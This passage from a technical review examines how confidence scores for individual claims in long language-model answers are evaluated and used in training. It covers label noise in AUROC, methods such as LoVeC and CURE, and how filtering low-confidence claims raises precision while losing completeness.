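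Bouchard and colleagues also report that a cutoff for accepting claims, tuned on one dataset, works nearly as well on the other. With Llama 4 Maverick and entailment, the F1 score on science and geography questions was 0.844 with a cutoff tuned on that dataset and 0.829 with one tuned on biographies. But 73.4% of the science and geography claims were correct, so accepting every claim would have given an F1 of about 0.85. The test therefore provides little evidence that either cutoff was useful.

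### Easy topics can flatter the ranking

Both studies pool claims from all answers when they compute AUROC, so part of the score may come from distinguishing familiar topics from obscure ones.

Ranking was better on biographies than on the science and geography questions, perhaps because the biographies cover people of widely varying fame, whereas Bouchard and colleagues chose the other topics for having the longest Wikipedia articles. The average entailment score for an answer also predicted its accuracy much better on biographies, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.73 compared with 0.09 to 0.50. This suggests that the score distinguishes well between familiar and unfamiliar topics. Neither study reports how well the scores rank claims within a single answer.

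### What wrong labels do to AUROC

All of these figures are calculated as if the checker's labels were correct. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what happens when some labels are wrong.

If the errors have nothing to do with the confidence scores, AUROC moves towards 0.5. Their formula simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

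In Amatya and colleagues' audit of VeriScore, 97% of the "correct" labels and 65% of the "incorrect" labels were right. At those rates, a signal with a true AUROC of 0.85 would appear to have an AUROC of 0.72.

Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's splitting and labelling by hand on 30 samples and found an error rate of 6.4%. If 6.4% of each kind of label were wrong, a measured AUROC of 0.83 would mean a true AUROC of about 0.88. Random errors like these shrink the measured differences between methods but shouldn't change their order, given enough data.

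Unreliable labels could also exaggerate the advantage of claims over sentences. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade samples that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already labelled. The two models' labels agreed with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.84 for claims but only 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences, which often mix true and false information. If sentence labels are less reliable, sentence AUROC will be lower even for an equally good confidence signal.

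### When the labels and the confidence share a bias

Labeling errors that correlate with the confidence score are more serious because they can change which method appears best. The product of token probabilities falls as an answer gets longer, and so does ROUGE-L. If an evaluator uses ROUGE-L to decide which answers are correct, long answers tend to get both low confidence and "incorrect" labels, whether or not they are wrong.

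Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence methods under seven ways of labelling answers, using four models of about 7 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions. The models answered in one sentence. Answer length alone, used as a confidence score, was competitive with real methods when word overlap or text similarity supplied the labels, but it came last when judge models supplied them. Judge models agreed best with human labels on the 450 answers that had them.

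The researchers therefore recommend judge models, but they warn against using the same model both to judge an answer and to assign its confidence. If GPT-4o had wrongly learned that Colombia ratified the treaty, it could assign the claim high confidence and then mark it correct. Giving the judge a source to check against reduces this risk.

Agreement between answers and the labels may also both favor well-known facts, because models repeat these facts often and a checker can easily find evidence for them. A true but obscure detail about the sanitary work might appear in no other sampled answer and no retrieved passage. It would get low confidence and an "unsupported" label, and the evaluation would count this as a success. Long-form studies that rely on agreement could therefore overstate their results, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

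Measured calibration also depends on how strict the checker is. Suppose a model gives 100 claims a confidence of 0.8, and 80 of them are true. If the checker wrongly marks 15 of the true claims as unsupported, measured accuracy is 0.65 and measured ECE is 0.15, even though the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. A developer who then lowered the confidences to 0.65 would be fitting them to the checker's mistakes.

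Amit and colleagues built SALT partly to avoid such label errors. Another problem they point out is that taking a claim out of its context separates it from the token probabilities of the original text.

### Does calibration get worse for smaller units?

SALT's results seem to conflict with those for atomic calibration. Amit and colleagues found that calibration was fairly similar for single units, such as matrix entries, and whole lines. Zhang and colleagues found that calibration was clearly worse for claims than for whole answers.

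The studies measured different things, though. In atomic calibration, the label for an answer is the share of its claims that are true, so errors in confidence can cancel out. SALT scores each line against the answer key as a single larger unit. The closest comparison in free text is between claims and sentences, because Bouchard and colleagues' checker gives each sentence, like each claim, one yes-or-no label. In their study, the ECE of entailment on biographies was also fairly stable, at 0.10 to 0.15 for claims and 0.13 to 0.17 for sentences.

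SALT also recalibrated its scores before computing ECE, while Zhang and colleagues deliberately reported raw scores. Recalibration matches confidence to accuracy separately for each model and task, so it should remove much of any difference between small and large units.

Findings differ on whether confidence ranks larger or smaller units better. In SALT, it ranked lines better than single units, but in free text it ranked claims better than sentences. This may be because SALT computes confidence from token probabilities, and a line provides more tokens than a single unit. An entailment model instead checks whether a sampled answer supports a sentence, which is hard to score when the sentence contains five claims and the sample covers only four. Computing both signals on the same answers, with human labels for claims and sentences, would help show whether the signal or the material causes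 the difference.

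## Training and filtering by confidence, and what it does to completeness

Confidence scores apply only to the claims an answer makes, so calibration doesn't measure what the answer omits. Suppose a model is asked how the Panama Canal came to be built, and a complete answer is expected to include ten facts. If the model replies only "The canal opened in August 1914" and gives that claim a confidence of 1, its calibration is perfect because the claim is true, but it has left out nine of the ten facts.

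Researchers now use confidence to change what models write. Some train a model to give a confidence score for each statement it makes. Others delete claims with low scores, or train the model to leave out low-confidence claims. Deleting claims usually makes an answer more accurate, but it also removes some true claims, and calibration measures don't reflect this loss of completeness.

### From "I believe" to a score from 0 to 10

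In 2024, Neil Band and colleagues proposed linguistic calibration, an early approach that trains a model to express doubt in long answers with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am 70% uncertain". They used reinforcement learning, in which a formula scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Readers understand such phrases easily, but a program can't readily sort claims by them, and "I believe" could mean 60% or 95%.

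Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, used numbers instead. They trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to add a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. During training, a checker model compares each sentence with collected evidence and rates its factuality on the same scale. With both numbers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the main part of the reward is, apart from a constant multiplier:

reward = average over sentences of 1 + [f × log c + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)] ÷ R

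Here f is the sentence's factuality, c is the model's confidence and R is a scaling constant. For a false sentence, the part in square brackets is −0.1 at a confidence of 0.1, −0.9 at 0.6 and −2.3 at 0.9, so the penalty grows with confidence. If a sentence has a 70% chance of being true, the expected reward is highest at a confidence of 0.7, so exaggerating confidence lowers it.

The formula doesn't penalise falsehood itself, since a false sentence given a confidence of 0 earns as much as a true one given 10. It slightly favours safe content, because even a well-calibrated model earns less on average for a sentence with a 60% chance of being true than for one it is sure about. The published code adds a bonus for factual correctness, but it is worth at most 1.5 points, compared with about 32 for a perfect confidence score.

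Zhang and colleagues compared two training methods. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those with above-average rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. In this study, both answers in a pair contained the same sentences, but the preferred one had the checker's scores and the rejected one had random wrong scores.

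They also tested the models in two settings. In free-form tagging, the model writes an answer and scores it along the way. In iterative tagging, it scores a fixed text one sentence at a time, so every method assesses the same content. These are the iterative results for Llama 3 8B, compared with LUQ, the method based on agreement between sampled answers. ECE-M is the version of ECE for partly correct text.

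| Method | WildHallu: ECE-M | WildHallu: rank correlation | Biographies: ECE-M | Biographies: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Imitating correct scores only | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| GRPO | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

The trained models were far better calibrated than LUQ but only slightly better at ranking true sentences above false ones. Part of the calibration gain probably comes from the training labels, which LUQ doesn't use. Recalibrating LUQ on the same labels might close much of the gap, but the comparison doesn't include a recalibrated version.

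The clearer advantage is speed. On 792 prompts, free-form tagging with Gemma 2 9B was about 20 times faster than LUQ, which generates extra answers and compares them with the original. The trained model writes only a few more tokens per sentence.

One of the paper's examples shows why the scores should still be read with caution. In an answer about *Daubert*, the US Supreme Court case on scientific evidence, the model gave only 5 out of 10 to the false claim that every state had to adopt the ruling. But it gave 8 to another false claim, that responsibility for evaluating expert evidence had passed to a panel of scientific advisers. Three sentences later, it correctly assigned that responsibility to the judge, with a score of 10.

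This method deletes nothing, and answers stayed about the same length after training. They averaged 134 words before training, 131 after GRPO and 134 after DPO. Average factuality rose from 0.72 to 0.73 with GRPO and 0.74 with DPO. However, the researchers didn't measure coverage of expected facts, so they could have missed a shift from specific facts to safe generalities.

### Deleting the doubtful claims

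In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard and colleagues tested uncertainty-aware decoding, a method that Mingjian Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2024. It splits an answer into claims, scores each one, deletes those below a cutoff and has a language model rewrite the answer from the rest.

Deleting the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Accuracy also rose for the other models and for the science and geography questions, though by varying amounts. Filtering by entailment, the simple agreement method, generally helped most.

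Bouchard and colleagues didn't report how much true content the filter removed, but their figures allow an estimate. Of every 100 claims, 72 were true before filtering. The filter kept 50, of which about 45 were true. It therefore removed about 23 of the 28 false claims and 27 of the 72 true ones, so more than half of the claims it removed were true.

Filtering is unlikely to remove claims at random. A filter based on agreement would tend to keep the Panama Canal's opening date and delete William Gorgas's sanitary work, which a model seldom mentions. Deleting a claim can also make the remaining answer misleading, for example if the filter keeps the claim that Panama became independent but removes the one about Roosevelt's warships.

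The network methods can also add facts that the original answer left out when they rewrite it, because they score every distinct claim from all the sampled answers, about three times as many as a single answer contains. This could make answers more complete, but the study measured only accuracy.

The researchers also warn that a filtered answer sounds more certain and gives no sign that anything is missing. Their software therefore keeps the original answer and the score of every claim, including the deleted ones.

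### A reward that guards against short and irrelevant answers

Training for accuracy alone can shorten answers even without an explicit filter. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues found that their model learned to write much shorter answers when the reward depended only on factuality. In their DPO training pairs, the more accurate answer also tended to be shorter. The model could therefore learn brevity instead of accuracy, so they kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 10%.

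Their reward for reinforcement learning has three terms. With S supported claims and N unsupported ones, it is:

reward = S ÷ (S + N + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and overall quality. The extra 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero and lowers the score of very short answers. An answer made up of one true claim scores 0.5 on this term, while one made up of ten true claims scores 0.91. The logarithm makes each further supported claim add less, so the fifth adds 0.18λ and the fortieth adds 0.025λ.

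The ranking of the earlier canal answers depends heavily on the judge. Answer A, with four true claims, gets 0.80 on the first term. Answer B, with nine true claims and three false ones, gets 0.69. Answer C, with ten true claims that mostly describe the modern canal, gets 0.91 and also the largest bonus for detail. Only the third term, the judge's single yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer, can keep C from scoring highest.

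In their tests, the judge preferred the new answers at least as often as the originals, and the number of supported claims per answer rose by 23% on average. That number doesn't measure whether the answers covered more of the facts readers needed.

### CURE

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, add explicit confidence to this kind of training. With their method, CURE, the model first reasons about the question and lists possible claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. It then drops claims below 0.8 and writes the answer from the rest, with the confidence shown after each claim. Training has three stages:

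1. The model learns the format from examples, and then GRPO rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the model's reasoning.
2. DPO adjusts the confidences. Another model corrects the scores in an answer but leaves its claims unchanged, and the corrected version becomes the preferred one.
3. GRPO rewards correct claims. The reward doesn't apply to the tokens that express confidence, so this stage shouldn't undo the second.

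The reward in the third stage adds up a score for each claim:

reward = sum over claims of (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.6

A correct claim therefore adds 0.4 to the score and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. An answer gets −1 if it is badly formatted or scores too low for relevance, checkability or faithfulness.

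Liu and Wang separated the stages because rewarding accuracy and calibration together worked badly. As the model got more claims right, it could earn most of the calibration reward by being confident about everything, and about 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9. On FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to produce false claims, the joint version reached an AUROC of at most 0.621, compared with 0.667 for CURE.

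With Llama 3.1 8B, CURE was more accurate than Chen and colleagues' method on all three main datasets, at 84.4% against 77.1% on FactBench, 90.2% against 79.4% on LongFact and 65.9% against 47.1% on biographies. The "39.9%" improvement in the abstract is the relative gain on biographies. The researchers scored CURE on the claims it listed itself but used VeriScore to extract claims from the other models' answers, so some of the difference may come from how the claims were counted.

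The biography results show what each stage did:

| Stage | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.7 | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Learning the format | 51.5 | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| Reward for relevant, checkable claims | 49.2 | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| Calibration | 64.7 | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| Reward for correct claims | 65.9 | 0.189 | 0.676 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the calibration stage. The training pairs in that stage changed only the confidences, so accuracy probably rose because the filter got better at identifying false claims, not because the model learned new facts about people.

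The finished model was also worse calibrated on biographies than the original, whose confidence came from token probabilities. Liu and Wang attribute the original's good scores to its low accuracy and uniformly low confidence. That could explain its ECE, but not its AUROC, which depends only on how the claims rank by confidence.

Liu and Wang scored CURE against FactRBench's lists of expected facts, a test the other methods here didn't get, and report that recall stayed competitive with the original model's. Their graph plots recall against accuracy for different cutoffs and penalties. But the recall comes from FactRBench and the accuracy is an average over the three main datasets, so the graph doesn't show how filtering changed the accuracy and completeness of the same answers. Because FactRBench's lists include many inessential facts, a small drop in recall could mean that an answer lost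 only minor details or that it lost the main point.

### Training a model to leave out what it doubts

Calibration-aware generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, trains a model to filter its answer as it writes. The researchers had models answer questions from Reddit and used VeriScore to check each step of the reasoning. They labelled a step reliable if the share of its claims that were supported reached a cutoff. GPT-5 then rewrote each answer to rely only on the reliable steps, without adding any information. The researchers trained the models to produce both the labels and the shortened answers.

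Changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" partway through made the final answers longer, and the reverse change made them shorter.

The table shows averages over five benchmarks. The middle column for each measure shows results for a reward of the same form as Chen and colleagues', which the researchers tested for comparison. Recall means recall at K, which is capped at 1.

| Model | Precision: original | reward | calibration-aware | Recall at K: original | reward | calibration-aware |
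|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 64.1 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 70.8 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 72.5 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 73.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 79.0 |

Precision rose by about 8 to 11 points for every model. Recall fell for the three Qwen models and rose for the two Llama models. The rise in recall probably has little to do with filtering. The Llama models had no built-in reasoning, so the researchers first trained them to reason, and the comparison reward raised their recall even more. Calibration-aware training produced lower recall than the comparison reward for all five models.

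A further round of training, in which the smaller models learned from a larger one, recovered some of the lost recall. For Qwen3-4B, recall rose to 73.1 while precision stayed at about 65.

Recall at K may also miss much of what the models dropped. The Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, yet Qwen3-14B's recall fell by only one point. Some of the deleted text was presumably false or contained no checkable claims, but the metric also counts at most K supported claims. If K is 20, an answer with 40 supported claims can lose half of them and still have a recall of 1. The study didn't compare the answers with lists of expected facts, so it doesn't show whether the models dropped background details or essential facts.

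Filtering individual claims is still much better than refusing whole questions. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain from questions it was likely to get wrong reduced its recall from 79.4 to 32.1.

### The price of an omission

Answer B to the canal question contains twelve claims. Nine are true, and eight of those cover expected facts. Two of the three false claims contradict expected facts.

Suppose a filter deletes the two contradictions and two of the true claims that state expected facts. Seven of the remaining eight claims are true, and they cover six of the ten expected facts.

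| | B | B after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Share of expected facts covered | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| F1 of precision and coverage | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| GAMUT tier score | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Filtering lowers B's F1 but greatly raises its score under GAMUT's formula. The formula gives each contradiction a weight of two, in both the points it subtracts and the total it divides by, so B scores (8 − 4) ÷ (8 + 4) = 0.33 before filtering. After filtering, the four uncovered facts earn no points, and the score is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60. With a weight of one, B would score 0.60 both before and after, so filtering raises the score only if the weight is above one.

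A filter that deleted only the two contradictions would avoid most of this conflict, raising F1 to 0.85 and the GAMUT score to 0.80. The trade-off is more severe when confidence scores are worse at ranking true claims above false ones. The better methods have AUROCs of around 0.67 to 0.8 on free text, so any filter strict enough to catch most errors will also delete a good deal of true content.

An appendix to *Only Say What You Know* derives the best cutoff from the value of a true claim (u) and the cost of a false one (h). A claim with probability p of being true is worth keeping if p × u is at least (1 − p) × h, which means that:

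cutoff = h ÷ (u + h)

The same formula can be run backwards to find the price that a cutoff implies, assuming that the confidences are calibrated:

| Cutoff | Where it applies | Cost of an error, if a true claim is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Labelling steps in *Only Say What You Know* | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | CURE's reward during training | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | CURE's filter when it writes the answer | 4 |

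The first of these weightings treats an error as less serious than an omission, which is surprising in a method for reducing false claims. The researchers compared cutoffs from 0.2 to 0.6, and those around 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best VeriScore F1. When an answer has fewer than K supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The trained models scored about 0.8 on two of the three datasets, and half of that is 0.4. The chosen cutoff may therefore reflect the scoring formula more than readers' preferences.

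CURE's two cutoffs also imply different penalties for a wrong claim, so its training encourages some claims that its filter later removes. This may be reasonable, because a user can change the filter's cutoff without retraining the model. Someone who plans to check every claim could lower the cutoff to 0.4, while someone asking about a drug dose might want it well above 0.8.

A single cutoff still treats all true claims as equally valuable. A reader of canal history can do without the maximum length of ships but needs to know that Colombia rejected the treaty. If a model is only 60% sure of the rejection, it could keep the claim and mark it as uncertain, as LoVeC does, so that the reader at least knows what to check.
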